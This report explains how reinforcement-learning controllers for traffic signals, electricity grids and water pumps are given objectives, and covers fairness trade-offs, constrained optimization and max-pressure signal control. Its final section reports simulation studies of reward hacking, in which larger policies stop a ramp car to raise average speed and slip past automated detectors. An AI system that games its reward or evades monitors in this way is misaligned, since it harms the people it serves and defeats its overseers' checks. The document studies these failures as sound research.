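# Reinforcement Learning in Traffic, Power and Water Systems: Setting the Objective and Overseeing the Controller

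## How learned controllers run roads, power and water, and who is affected

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to earn the highest total score over time. A learned controller is one whose rule for acting comes from training, in this report by RL. RL became famous through games such as Go, but researchers have also applied it to traffic signals for more than two decades, and more recently to electricity grids and water networks, where a controller might rearrange the connections inside a substation or choose the speed of a pump.

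Someone has to write the score that a city's traffic controller learns to maximize, because roads don't come with rules that define one, as Go does. That score applies to everyone who uses the roads, including people who have never heard of the controller, so a mistake in it can affect all of them at once.

### One traffic signal

At a crossroads with a single signal, the controller receives an observation every few seconds. This is a short list of numbers describing the junction, including how many cars are standing in each lane, which direction has green, and perhaps how fast the moving cars are going. The controller then takes an action, which in most designs means choosing the next phase (a set of movements that can safely have green together) and its length. Soon afterwards, a formula called the reward function computes a single number, the reward, from the new state of the junction.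 The policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and training changes the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

What training maximizes is usually a discounted sum,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of RL for traffic signals, give the reason for looking ahead at all: clearing one intersection now may jam another a step later.

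Many methods estimate the discounted sum of rewards that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, written $Q(s,a)$. At first the estimates are uninformative and the actions are close to random. After each step, the program adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the new situation, and shifts its old estimate a little toward that total. After enough steps, the policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$.

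An RL signal controller needs far more practice than a real street could provide or its users would tolerate, so it trains in a simulator that moves each car according to its own speed and that of the vehicles around it. No simulator matches the street exactly, and researchers call the difference the reality gap. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no RL signal controller operating on a real street. Some now do, but training still mostly takes place in simulators. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RL methods that still rely on simulators and still minimize measures such as average travel time.

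A learned policy that controls a real system needs a safety guard, a fixed rule outside the policy that blocks or replaces forbidden actions. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) lists two rules that could serve as guards for traffic signals: a yellow and all-red interval, which can last 3 to 6 seconds, and a minimum green time long enough for pedestrians to cross.

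### What the reward leaves out

Researchers use narrow reward formulas. In the literature that Chen and colleagues draw on, 30% of studies base the reward on queue length, 13% on delay (extra travel time compared with an unobstructed trip), 9% on waiting time and 4% on throughput (the number of vehicles that get through). According to Wei and colleagues, a typical reward is a weighted sum of several such terms. They account for pedestrians through the minimum green time, but none of the efficiency measures they list includes the time pedestrians spend waiting to cross.

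Each of these quantities is a proxy objective, something measurable that the controller optimizes in place of what people want. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, since nobody can measure "a street that works" every five seconds. Reward misspecification is the gap between the reward function and what the public or the agency wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits that gap, scoring well on the proxy objective while doing worse on the true one. This can happen without malice or cleverness, because a search for high scores can find the gap by chance.

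An invented example shows this with arithmetic. A busy main road crosses a side street where one car is waiting and no others are coming. The controller acts every 5 seconds, its reward is minus the number of standing cars, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the signal never changes, the waiting car adds a penalty of 1 at every step, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Letting the car through means stopping the main road for three steps: one to change the lights, one of green for the side street, and one to change back. If two cars arrive on the main road per step and four can leave per step of green, the main-road queue grows to 2, 4 and 6, then shrinks to 4, 2 and 0. With the side-street car's wait during the first change included, the discounted total is about 15.7, compared with 10 if the signal never changes.

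So the policy with the best score leaves that driver at the red light indefinitely. If a second car pulls up behind, the penalty is 20 for leaving both waiting and 16.7 for releasing both, so the light changes. A plain timer would have scored worse but let the first driver go. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty for leaving the lone car waiting is 100, and the light changes immediately. A cap on the length of any red light would also fix the problem, once somebody had noticed it. But the person best placed to notice is the driver, who has no way of knowing that the discount factor is the cause.

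### How the three systems run without learning

Learned controllers are installed in systems that already have controllers, many of them automatic. The simplest traffic signals repeat a fixed-time plan, in which engineers divide the green time based on traffic counts. They may use different plans for different hours. Actuated signals add detectors and a few rules, such as keeping the light green while cars keep coming and nobody is waiting on the cross street. Adaptive controllers continually retime the signals using live data, but they follow rules written by engineers and do not learn.

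SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, may be the most widespread adaptive controller. It is used at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains that detectors send data to a central computer at the end of every green. SCATS then adjusts the length of the signal cycle, the share of the cycle each traffic movement gets, and the time between the starts of green at neighboring intersections.

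Wei and colleagues explain how the software divides the cycle. Suppose 12 cars crossed during a movement's 30 seconds of green, with gaps between them totalling 21 seconds. If cars following as closely as the road allows leave gaps of 1 second each, the gaps would have totalled only 12 seconds, so 9 seconds of green were wasted. The "degree of saturation" is therefore (30 − 9)/30 = 0.7. The software estimates the same figure for each other plan in its library (25 seconds of green would have given 0.7 × 30/25 = 0.84), adds up each plan's figures over all phases, and runs the plan with the lowest total next. A traffic engineer can check this calculation on paper, but a learned policy is often a neural network, which has no such calculation to check.

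SCOOT, the British counterpart, adjusts signal timings in small steps instead of picking them from a library. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from DETR, then the UK transport department, gives the size of each step. SCOOT can make each change of lights 1 to 4 seconds earlier or later. Once a cycle, it can shift an intersection's timing relative to its neighbors by 4 seconds. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when traffic is building fast, it can lengthen or shorten the whole cycle by up to 16 seconds. It ranks the options by a performance index based on predicted vehicle delays and stops, so a proxy objective was in use on the roads well before RL was.

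The same leaflet estimates that SCOOT cuts delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans and 20% compared with typical ones, which are often out of date. Fixed plans lose about 3% of their value a year as traffic shifts. DETR was funding SCOOT's development and recommending it to local authorities, so those figures deserve some caution, though fixed plans do get worse if nobody updates them. Many signals still lack adaptive control. In a 2023 survey reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36% of the state highway districts that run signals used it, as did 21% of local agencies. Among those users, 86% of the districts and 55% of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections. An RL controller would choose the phase and its duration every few seconds, replacing a timer in one town and SCATS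 in another.

Electricity grids run on optimization that people supervise. According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, the grid operator in each organized US market picks the lowest-cost mix of resources for each hour of the next day, then updates the dispatch every few minutes. In Texas, the dispatch is updated every five minutes, and a separate regulation service keeps the grid's frequency steady (ERCOT, *Real-Time Market Operations*, 2025).

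*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the work of the human operators who monitor the high-voltage network from control centers. They must keep every line below the load at which it overheats, hold the voltage in a safe range, and match generation to consumption. When a line comes close to its limit, they can order power plants to change their output, which costs money, or change the layout of the grid by switching a line off or splitting a substation into two electrical nodes. Changing the layout costs almost nothing, but there are so many possible layouts that it is hard to choose among them with standard optimization, and operators often rely on experience.

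RL researchers have worked on that decision. In 2019 RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, using simulated grids that advance in 5-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues present RL as a possible aid to operators, who may overlook cheap options. Under that approach, operators would still make the final decision.

Control is less uniform in water systems. Much of the equipment works on set points. For example, a pump starts when the tank level falls to one mark and stops when it reaches another, a valve holds downstream pressure at a chosen value, and a treatment plant doses chemicals to a target. Operators monitor the equipment remotely and step in when an alarm sounds. Many storm drains and basins have no active control, only a fixed outlet.

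In water systems, RL would take over control of pump speeds and schedules and the valves on storm basins. *Deep reinforcement Learning Challenges and Opportunities for Urban Water Systems*, by Negm, Ma and Aggidis, reviews the attempts, nearly all of them on computer models of networks. A pump scheduler that Hu and colleagues trained to keep electricity bills low and tank levels steady produces a schedule in 0.4 seconds. Older rules can still be hard to beat. A storm basin controller that Mullapudi and colleagues trained on a model of a watershed in Ann Arbor, Michigan, did better than leaving the basins uncontrolled but worse than a simple rule that fills them equally.

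Water systems also provide an example of a proxy objective. In a pump controller by Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, part of the reward is called consumer satisfaction. According to a review by Negm and colleagues, it is calculated as the number of problematic nodes in the pipe network divided by the number of all nodes. The ratio includes no information about consumers, so a node that feeds a hospital counts the same as one that feeds a car wash, and cloudy water at acceptable pressure would presumably count as satisfactory. The problem is worse than it would be at a traffic light because harm can take longer to appear. A change of flow may spoil water quality, and pressure settings that look reasonable in the short term may slowly wear out the pipes. The review warns that by the time such damage appears, it is hard to trace back to the decisions that caused it.

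### Why the people affected have so little say

Drivers do not choose the traffic signals on their roads, and a household has one water main and one grid connection, which it can realistically leave only by moving. People also share the capacity of these systems, so serving one person often means worse service for another. For example, a green light for one driver means a red light for drivers on the cross street. On a power grid, an operator cannot send electricity from a chosen plant to a chosen customer, and when a line goes out of service, its load spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them.

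Some of the people a controller makes worse off are outside the area where its performance is measured. SCOOT has a feature called "gating", which holds traffic back on the approaches to a sensitive stretch of road once that stretch fills past a threshold. Engineers used it in Kingston, in southwest London, to stop the town center's one-way system from locking up. Gating moves the queue to streets where, according to DETR, it does not affect critical junctions. This is sensible engineering, but people may live on those streets, and a delay figure for the town center alone would show only the improvement. An RL controller whose reward covers only one intersection or district could learn to move queues in the same way, without an engineer choosing where they go.

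A controller can only score what sensors detect. London's new signal-timing system, FUSION, is meant to serve the needs of all road users, whereas the older SCOOT system minimized vehicle delay and stops, according to the trade publication Highways News. Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026) promises more cameras that can tell pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users apart, in a city with 6,400 signal-controlled junctions and crossings. Counting pedestrians makes it possible to weigh their time against drivers' time numerically, but it does not determine how much weight each should get.

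Drivers and pedestrians at a badly timed light have to wait, and the pedestrians may not know whether a timer, SCATS or a neural network controls it, or whether anything is wrong. People who are harmed often do not complain, and the city does not lose them as customers. By contrast, a listener who dislikes a music app's recommendations can skip the song, leave one star, write to the company or cancel, and all of these show up in figures the company watches because its income depends on them.

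The engineers who wrote the reward, the operators in the control room, residents, auditors and courts might all be able to point out that such a controller's objective is wrong, but each sees a different part of the system.

The evidence on how well these systems work comes in several kinds. Theory can prove limits on what any single formula can do for many people at once, and those limits hold in any city. Simulations can show, step by step, how a policy exploits a bad reward, though only in a world the researchers built. Field deployments involve real traffic and water, but the people who report the results may also have chosen what to measure. A case report establishes that a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur. Service statistics can show who gets less, but seldom why, and complaint records miss everyone who didn't complain. Studies of operators cover people supervising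 automation under particular conditions. Legal and audit documents establish what someone must check, which may differ from what people check in practice.

Much of this material is about timers, SCOOT, SCATS and other automation that does not learn. It applies to learned controllers when the cause of a problem would be the same, such as an index that omits pedestrians or a neighborhood without detectors. It is little help in predicting what a trained policy will do with a loophole that no engineer anticipated.

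## What theory says about writing one objective for many people

In the previous section's hypothetical intersection, a discount factor kept one driver at a red light indefinitely. Even without a discount, a controller that gives every second of everyone's delay the same weight can leave drivers on a quiet street waiting for minutes. A short calculation shows why this happens, what drawbacks a remedy has, and who bears them.

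### A side street and a main road

Cars arrive on a side street at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the signal gives them a green every $T$ seconds. A driver who turns up at a random moment waits $T/2$ on average, so the side street accumulates $\lambda T/2$ vehicle-seconds of delay every second. Each of those greens stops the main road and costs its drivers $C$ vehicle-seconds, which is $C/T$ per second. The total is

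$$D(T) = \frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{C}{T}.$$

A longer $T$ raises the first term and lowers the second. The slope, $\lambda/2 - C/T^2$, is zero at $T = \sqrt{2C/\lambda}$, and that interval gives the least total delay.

To find $C$, suppose the main road gets a red of $r = 20$ seconds. Its flow $q$ is 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds. Its saturation flow $s$, the rate at which a standing queue drives off on green, is 3,600 an hour, or one per second. During the red the queue grows to $qr$, about 6.7 cars. On green it shrinks at the rate $s - q$ and takes another 10 seconds to clear. A plot of the queue against time is a triangle 30 seconds wide and 6.7 cars high, and its area is the delay:

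$$C = \frac{r^2 q}{2(1 - q/s)} = 100 \text{ vehicle-seconds}.$$

Traffic engineers have worked this way since the 1950s. *Analytical Delay Models for Signalized Intersections* gives an early version, which Wardrop developed in 1952.

With 60 side-street cars an hour, the best $T$ is about 110 seconds and the mean wait is 55 seconds. With 6 cars an hour, the best $T$ is about 346 seconds and the mean wait is 173 seconds. This mean wait is $\sqrt{C/2\lambda}$, so a street with a tenth of the traffic has a wait about three times as long. Although the objective counts every driver's waiting time equally, drivers on the quieter street wait longer because there are fewer of them. If the sensor does not count pedestrians, $\lambda$ is zero for them no matter how many are waiting, and the best $T$ is infinite.

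A cap of 120 seconds on $T$ cuts the mean wait on the 6-car street from about 173 seconds to 60. The main road stops more often, and each of its 1,200 cars loses about 1.6 seconds more. Total delay rises from 35 vehicle-minutes an hour to 56, because the delay added on the main road exceeds the time saved by the 6 cars.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that cars arrive evenly, that every queue clears before the next red, and that each car carries one person. It also ignores the time side-street cars take to drive off and counts the hundredth second of a wait as no worse than the first.

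The example depends most on the assumption that the lights follow a fixed timetable. At 6 cars an hour and one green every 346 seconds, about half a car arrives per green, so many greens serve an empty street. A detector that triggered a green only when a car arrived would cut total delay to about 10 vehicle-minutes an hour, and the side-street driver would wait only for the lights to change. The example therefore describes people who enter the controller's calculations only as an average, such as drivers at a broken detector or pedestrians at a crossing with no button.

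A working detector does not always help, though. Hendriks, in *Equity in traffic light control*, a 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a single road user on a side road at rush hour. A controller free to choose any order of greens will probably find it optimal to keep that person waiting until the rush is over. The formula for $C$ gives the same result if the main-road flow is 3,240 vehicles an hour and will drop back to 1,200 within 28 minutes. At the higher flow, the same 20-second red adds 1,800 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 100, so the total is lower if the driver waits for the flow to drop.

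### Adding up many people's outcomes

Minimizing $D(T)$ is the utilitarian rule: add up everyone's delay and make the sum as small as possible. Much of the RL literature on signals follows it without any mention of ethics. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, proved that a reward of minus the queue length amounts to minimizing average travel time. The proof is a matter of counting. A queue of seven cars for one second is seven seconds of waiting, so the queue lengths summed over time equal the waits summed over drivers. Queue length is the most common basis for rewards in the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, so a good share of that work maximizes a utilitarian sum. (The proof sets the discount factor to 1. With a lower one, the equivalence is no longer exact.)

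Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that optimizing the sum may sacrifice some users for an efficient total. The opposite rule, worst-off first, makes the worst outcome for any person as good as possible, regardless of the total. In the example, if each driver is assigned the mean wait on their street, the side-street drivers remain worst off even at $T = 30$ seconds, the shortest interval at which the main road can clear its queue, so the rule selects that interval. Side-street drivers then wait 15 seconds on average and main-road drivers lose 10. Total delay is almost six times the minimum, for the benefit of 6 people an hour. The main road also has no spare capacity at this setting, so in real traffic, which comes in bursts, the interval would have to be somewhat longer.

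Several formulas fall between these two rules. One that RL researchers have studied extensively is the generalized Gini welfare function. It sorts people's outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted sum in which the worst outcome gets the largest weight:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_D > 0.$$

Here $v_i^{\uparrow}$ is the $i$-th lowest outcome, and a driver's outcome is minus the delay. The function approaches the utilitarian sum as the weights approach equality, and it approaches worst-off first as $w_1$ approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Siddique and colleagues chose it for three properties: the score rises if someone gains and nobody loses, it stays the same if two people swap outcomes, and it rises if a unit of benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the two don't trade places (the Pigou-Dalton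 principle).

For the side street, if the 6 worst-off drivers each have $k$ times the weight of any other driver, with nearly equal weights within each group, the best interval becomes $\sqrt{2C/k\lambda}$, or $346/\sqrt{k}$ seconds. With $k = 3$, it is 200 seconds.

| Rule for the 6-car street | Interval between greens | Mean wait, side street | Mean delay, main road | Total delay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
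| Sum | 346 s | 173 s | 0.9 s | 35 vehicle-min |
| Generalized Gini, $k = 3$ | 200 s | 100 s | 1.5 s | 40 vehicle-min |
| Cap of 120 s | 120 s | 60 s | 2.5 s | 56 vehicle-min |
| Worst-off first | 30 s | 15 s | 10 s | 202 vehicle-min |

The first steps away from the minimum sum increase it only slightly, because the curve is flat there. Going from 346 seconds to 200, main-road drivers lose 1.7 seconds for each second that side-street drivers save. Their loss for each second saved rises to 5 seconds between 200 and 120, and to 33 between 120 and 30. The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only one-for-one transfers, so it doesn't determine which of these losses is too high, and somebody has to decide that by choosing $k$.

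The function is different from the Gini index, the usual measure of inequality. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that minimizing the index itself can give wasteful results, because the index divides by the total. For example, a junction where everybody waits ten minutes has a perfect Gini index. Hendriks uses the index to measure how evenly a signal spreads delay, but considers it alongside average and maximum delay.

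Sorting also makes learning harder. The method described earlier builds its estimates one step at a time, which works because a plain sum splits into the reward now and the rewards later. A sorted sum can't be split this way because who is worst off depends on the whole history. Siddique and colleagues give a small example, with discounted rewards, in which the plan that is fairest from the starting point is no longer the fairest after the controller's first step. They show that this problem disappears when the objective is the long-run average. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find that a policy can also make up for earlier inequities if it keeps a record of what each user has received so far. At a junction, that would mean recording how long traffic on each approach has waited.

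### Limits in place of weights

The 120-second cap in the table is a different kind of rule. It fixes a level of service for the side street and lets the controller minimize delay within it. The general form is a constrained decision process, in which a policy $\pi$ must maximize one long-run total while keeping others above set levels:

$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

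The standard way to solve it is to turn each limit into a price. The Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \mu) = V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \big(V_i(\pi) - c_i\big),$$

adds a reward $\mu_i$ for every unit by which the policy beats limit $i$ and charges the same for every unit of shortfall. An ordinary RL algorithm can maximize this for given prices, and an outer loop raises the price of any limit the policy is missing.

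Suppose the limit in the example is a mean side-street wait of 60 seconds. Raising it to 61 seconds would save the junction 44 vehicle-seconds of total delay an hour, and this saving is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is equivalent to weighting a side-street driver's second at 8.3 times a main-road driver's, so the generalized Gini function with $k = 8.3$ also gives 120 seconds. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this correspondence is general, provided the rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. The best result under the limits then equals the result at the best set of multipliers, so limits and weights produce the same curve of trade-offs.

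Limits are usually easier to write down than weights, as Paternain and colleagues observe. They are probably easier to argue about too, because residents can have an opinion on whether one minute is an acceptable average wait, while hardly anyone has an opinion on a weight of 8.3. Limits also make it clear when a target is impossible. A mean wait of 10 seconds would need a green every 20 seconds, and since each green takes 20 seconds from the main road, the main road would never move. With weights, the same demand would produce some compromise, and nobody would learn that the target was out of reach.

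Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that even well-chosen weights may not produce the right policy if they stay fixed. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise stay in the hallway between them. If time in one room is rewarded more, the agent gains nothing by visiting the other, and if both are rewarded equally, it gains nothing by dividing its time between them. No fixed weighting therefore ensures that it meets both requirements. The researchers instead keep adjusting the weights while the controller runs, raising the reward for a neglected room until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible score. For a traffic signal, training once with a well-chosen "fairness weight"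 and then freezing it may not be enough.

Another problem is that these limits apply to averages. The mean wait can be below 60 seconds even if a driver occasionally waits ten minutes, as long as enough others get through quickly. In the example's fixed timetable, a cap on $T$ caps every wait, but with a learned controller, limiting the average doesn't limit individual waits. Guaranteeing every driver a maximum wait therefore requires a rule that acts on each wait, such as a safety guard that forces a green after 120 seconds.

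### Max pressure

The example so far has had one junction, but in a network, the cars that one signal releases join the queue at the next. A bad control rule can then let queues grow without end, even when the roads have room for the traffic. Max-pressure control does not learn, but in theory it prevents this, and its guarantee is the strongest in the field. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for routing packets through radio networks, which two groups independently adapted to traffic signals about twenty years later.

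Every few seconds, each junction calculates a pressure for each phase (a set of movements that share a green) and gives the next green to the phase with the highest pressure. For each movement, such as northbound cars turning left, it takes the number of cars waiting and subtracts the average number on the road they would enter, weighted by where cars usually turn next. It multiplies the difference by the movement's saturation flow, then adds up the results for the phase. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to enter a road that already holds 8, while 10 cars on the cross street are waiting to enter an empty road. With equal saturation flows, the comparison is 4 against 10, so the cross street goes first even though its queue is shorter. The junction needs no demand forecast or central computer.

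Pravin Varaiya's theorem of 2013 concerns which levels of traffic such a rule can handle. Call a demand feasible if some mix of signal settings would give every movement more capacity, on average, than the traffic that uses it. Max pressure keeps the long-run average queue finite for every feasible demand. Beyond the boundary of that range, no controller of any kind can. The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the queues, which Al Asif and colleagues write as $|X(t)|^2$. Under max pressure,

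$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \;\big|\; X(t)\,\big] \le k_c - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|,$$

where $k_c$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. Once the queues are large enough, the right-hand side is negative, so they tend to shrink. Adding the inequality up over a long period shows that the average of $|X(t)|$ cannot exceed $k_c/\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes that a road can hold any number of cars, that each turn has its own lane, and that drivers never change route to avoid a jam. Real queues can fill a road and block the junction behind it. Li and Jabari's later version of the rule keeps the guarantee when roads inside the network have limited room, but it still assumes unlimited room at the network's entrances.

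Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem only limits queue lengths, so it allows a single car to wait forever. Liu and Gayah (2022), in *TD-MP*, work through such a case with a version of max pressure that they had proved stable, which uses delay instead of the number of cars. Three phases share a junction where the signal updates every 4 seconds. A single car waits for phase 1, and no others arrive there. One car per second arrives for each of the other two phases, and a green clears two per second. In each 4-second step, the lone car adds 4 seconds of delay, while the four cars that arrive at whichever busy approach is at red add 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 seconds. Because 6 is more than 4, the green alternates between phases 2 and 3, and the lone car never moves. Counting cars gives the same result, because four cars are waiting at the busy approach and only one is waiting for phase 1.

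Liu and Gayah fix this by counting all the delay that the waiting cars have built up since they arrived. After two steps, the lone car has 8 seconds of delay against 6 and gets a green light. Al Asif and colleagues list the stability of this version, and of a learned variant, as unproven. Wang and colleagues built a max-pressure controller with a stability proof, then extended it and used RL to tune when it should change phase. In simulation, total delay was about 44% lower than under Li and Jabari's version, but the proof does not cover the tuned controller.

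A cap on waiting can preserve the stability guarantee, but for a smaller range of traffic. Xu and colleagues' 2024 pedestrian-friendly version forces a crossing to open once it has been shut for a set time, and they proved it stable for any demand that is feasible under that rule. In the side-street example, the main road can carry at most about 3,390 vehicles an hour with a 20-second red every 346 seconds, but only 3,000 with one every 120 seconds. The more frequent red makes no difference to stability at 1,200 vehicles an hour, but at 3,200 it would make the main-road queue grow for as long as the rush lasted.

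### Can the gains be shared some other way?

There is still a serious argument for minimizing total delay. Compared with the 120-second cap, leaving the interval at 346 seconds would save main-road drivers 1,961 seconds an hour and add 679 seconds of delay for side-street drivers. Main-road drivers would gain almost three times what side-street drivers lost, so they could compensate them in full and still be better off. On this view, the controller should minimize total delay, and taxes or public spending should address fairness.

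The arithmetic is right, but the compensation has to reach the people who lose. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of a driver's time is worth $18. Each side-street driver is then owed 57 cents a trip, and each main-road driver would have to pay about a quarter of a cent, which is less than it would cost to collect. The city could pay from its general budget instead, perhaps by fixing the side street's pavement, but it would receive no revenue from the gain, which is 1.6 seconds for each of 1,200 cars an hour. Somebody would also have to measure the loss first. A compensation scheme based on the controller's own figures would owe nothing to pedestrians whom the sensor does not count.

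A milder version of the argument assumes that each person's gains and losses even out over time, since people who live on side streets also drive on main roads. In the example, a resident loses 113 seconds at the end of their own street and gains 1.6 seconds at each junction they pass on a main road. They would have to pass about 69 such junctions per trip to break even.

The argument works better for electricity because the saving from running the grid more cheaply is in money, which can be shared with every customer through existing bills. A supplier could also credit the households whose service got worse, but a credit after an outage is little use to someone who depends on a medical device at home.

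The case for efficiency is strongest when an improvement leaves no one to compensate. A detector on the side street works better for both groups of drivers than the first three rows of the table, so it makes sense to install one before debating the value of $k$. Where a trade-off remains, changing the signal is often the least expensive way to compensate people, and a payment scheme is unlikely to help the worst-off driver as much for less. In simulation, Hendriks found settings that raised average delay by about one second and cut the longest delay by more than half a minute.

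### What the mathematics leaves open

Once a city has chosen an objective, it can calculate the best interval, how much each limit worsens the result, and the traffic at which the limits become impossible to meet, but the choice of objective can't be settled by mathematics. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the choice of welfare function as depending on a society's values. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report that traffic research has reached no consensus on what fairness means, and they evaluate signals by four definitions at once.

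Some of these choices, such as what to count, come before any formula. The table counts drivers. If the two streets counted equally, regardless of traffic, even minimizing the plain sum of their mean waits would lower the interval to the 30-second minimum. If the quiet street's six vehicles an hour were minibuses with ten passengers each, counting people would give that street 60 arrivals an hour and lower the interval to 110 seconds. Al Asif and colleagues describe a controller that multiplies each queue by the average number of passengers in its vehicles, and another that gives trucks and buses extra weight because they pollute more when they stop and start. Its designers acknowledged that it could reward dirtier vehicles with better service in the long run.

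Another choice is whether fairness should hold on average or every time. If a coin toss each morning decides which of two identical side streets waits five minutes while the other goes straight through, the streets fare equally over a year, but each morning one of them fares badly. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for scoring the average outcomes, which makes the coin toss perfectly fair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores each run of events and then averages the scores, which makes the coin toss unfair under any welfare function that penalizes inequality. The first approach may be good enough for commuters, who make the trip every day, but less so for an ambulance that makes it only once.

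Decisions of this kind can end up in a technical constant. A 2024 version of max pressure, which Al Asif and colleagues also describe, counts waiting pedestrians directly and multiplies their pressure by a number between 0 and 1. A crowd steps off a curb much faster than cars cross a stop line, so without the constant the signal would favor pedestrians too often. But "too often" is a judgment about whose time matters, and the stability theorem does not depend on that judgment being right.

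## Simulations in which the objective goes wrong

In a simulator, researchers can score a policy with both the reward it trained on and a second formula for what people wanted. If the first score rises while the second falls, the policy is reward hacking. Researchers already knew of isolated cases, many of them in video games. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used the two scores to study the problem systematically. They wrote faulty rewards on purpose, trained policies of increasing size on them, and recorded when the second score began to fall.

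### Three kinds of faulty reward

Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types and illustrate each with traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which saves fuel. A reward that includes both but gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted, and the cars will emit more carbon than the city wanted. An ontological error replaces the quantity the city cares about with another meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commute time. A scope error measures a quantity over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road would cost too much, a controller can push congestion onto local streets without losing any reward.

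Real faults don't always fit just one type. The sensor's failure to count pedestrians, described in the previous section, could be classed as a scope error or as a misweighting that gives pedestrians a weight of zero.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters in the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Training on five of the nine proxies produced policies with a low true reward.

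Four of the nine proxies were for traffic. One gave acceleration too little weight and did no damage. The three that failed gave lane changes too little weight, replaced commute time with speed, or measured speed only near a merge. In each of these three, the policy switched to a different behavior at a certain network size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

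### The car on the ramp

The policy in these traffic tests controls the acceleration of a few automated vehicles among simulated human drivers, not traffic signals. It observes only the position and speed of its own vehicles and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. A ramp signal could presumably cause the same failure by staying red, but Pan and colleagues did not test one.

In the best-known case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Policies with small networks merge, which slows the highway cars slightly. Policies with larger networks keep their vehicle stopped on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then no longer slow down for merging traffic, so average speed rises. Average commute time also rises, because the people in the stopped car never arrive.

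An invented example shows how average speed and average trip time can both rise. Twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 600 meters to travel. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 24 meters per second and takes 25 seconds. If it stops, the other twenty drive at 30 meters per second and take 20 seconds. Average speed rises from 24 to 28.6 meters per second, even counting the stopped car's speed as zero. If that car finishes its trip in five minutes, the average trip time rises from 25 seconds to about 33.

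With these numbers, stopping the ramp car raises average speed whenever there are more than four cars on the highway. Replacing speed with commute time would be an improvement, but it would not protect the ramp driver in heavier traffic. If more than 55 highway cars each save 5 seconds, the average commute time falls even when the ramp driver's trip takes five minutes. The "true" reward in this experiment is an average over everyone, so, like the plain sum in the previous section, it gives no extra weight to one person's long wait.

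Pan and colleagues found that checking beforehand whether a proxy correlates with the true reward is not enough to rule out reward hacking. Only the on-ramp speed reward correlated negatively with its true reward, but policies also hacked other proxies whose correlation was clearly positive.

They also tested whether automated detectors could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that a person had checked. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. On a bottleneck where the fault was misweighting, two of the three detectors scored 89%. On the on-ramp speed case, the same two scored 53% and 55%, and the third scored 71%. A person watching the ramp would easily notice the stopped car, but the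 detectors compared only how likely each policy was to take each action and did not check whether a car was stuck.

Researchers still use the on-ramp case as a test problem, for instance in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which is about methods for correcting a faulty reward.

### Average speed as a reward for signals

Average speed has also been tested as a reward for traffic signals, where it performed best in one careful comparison and worst in another.

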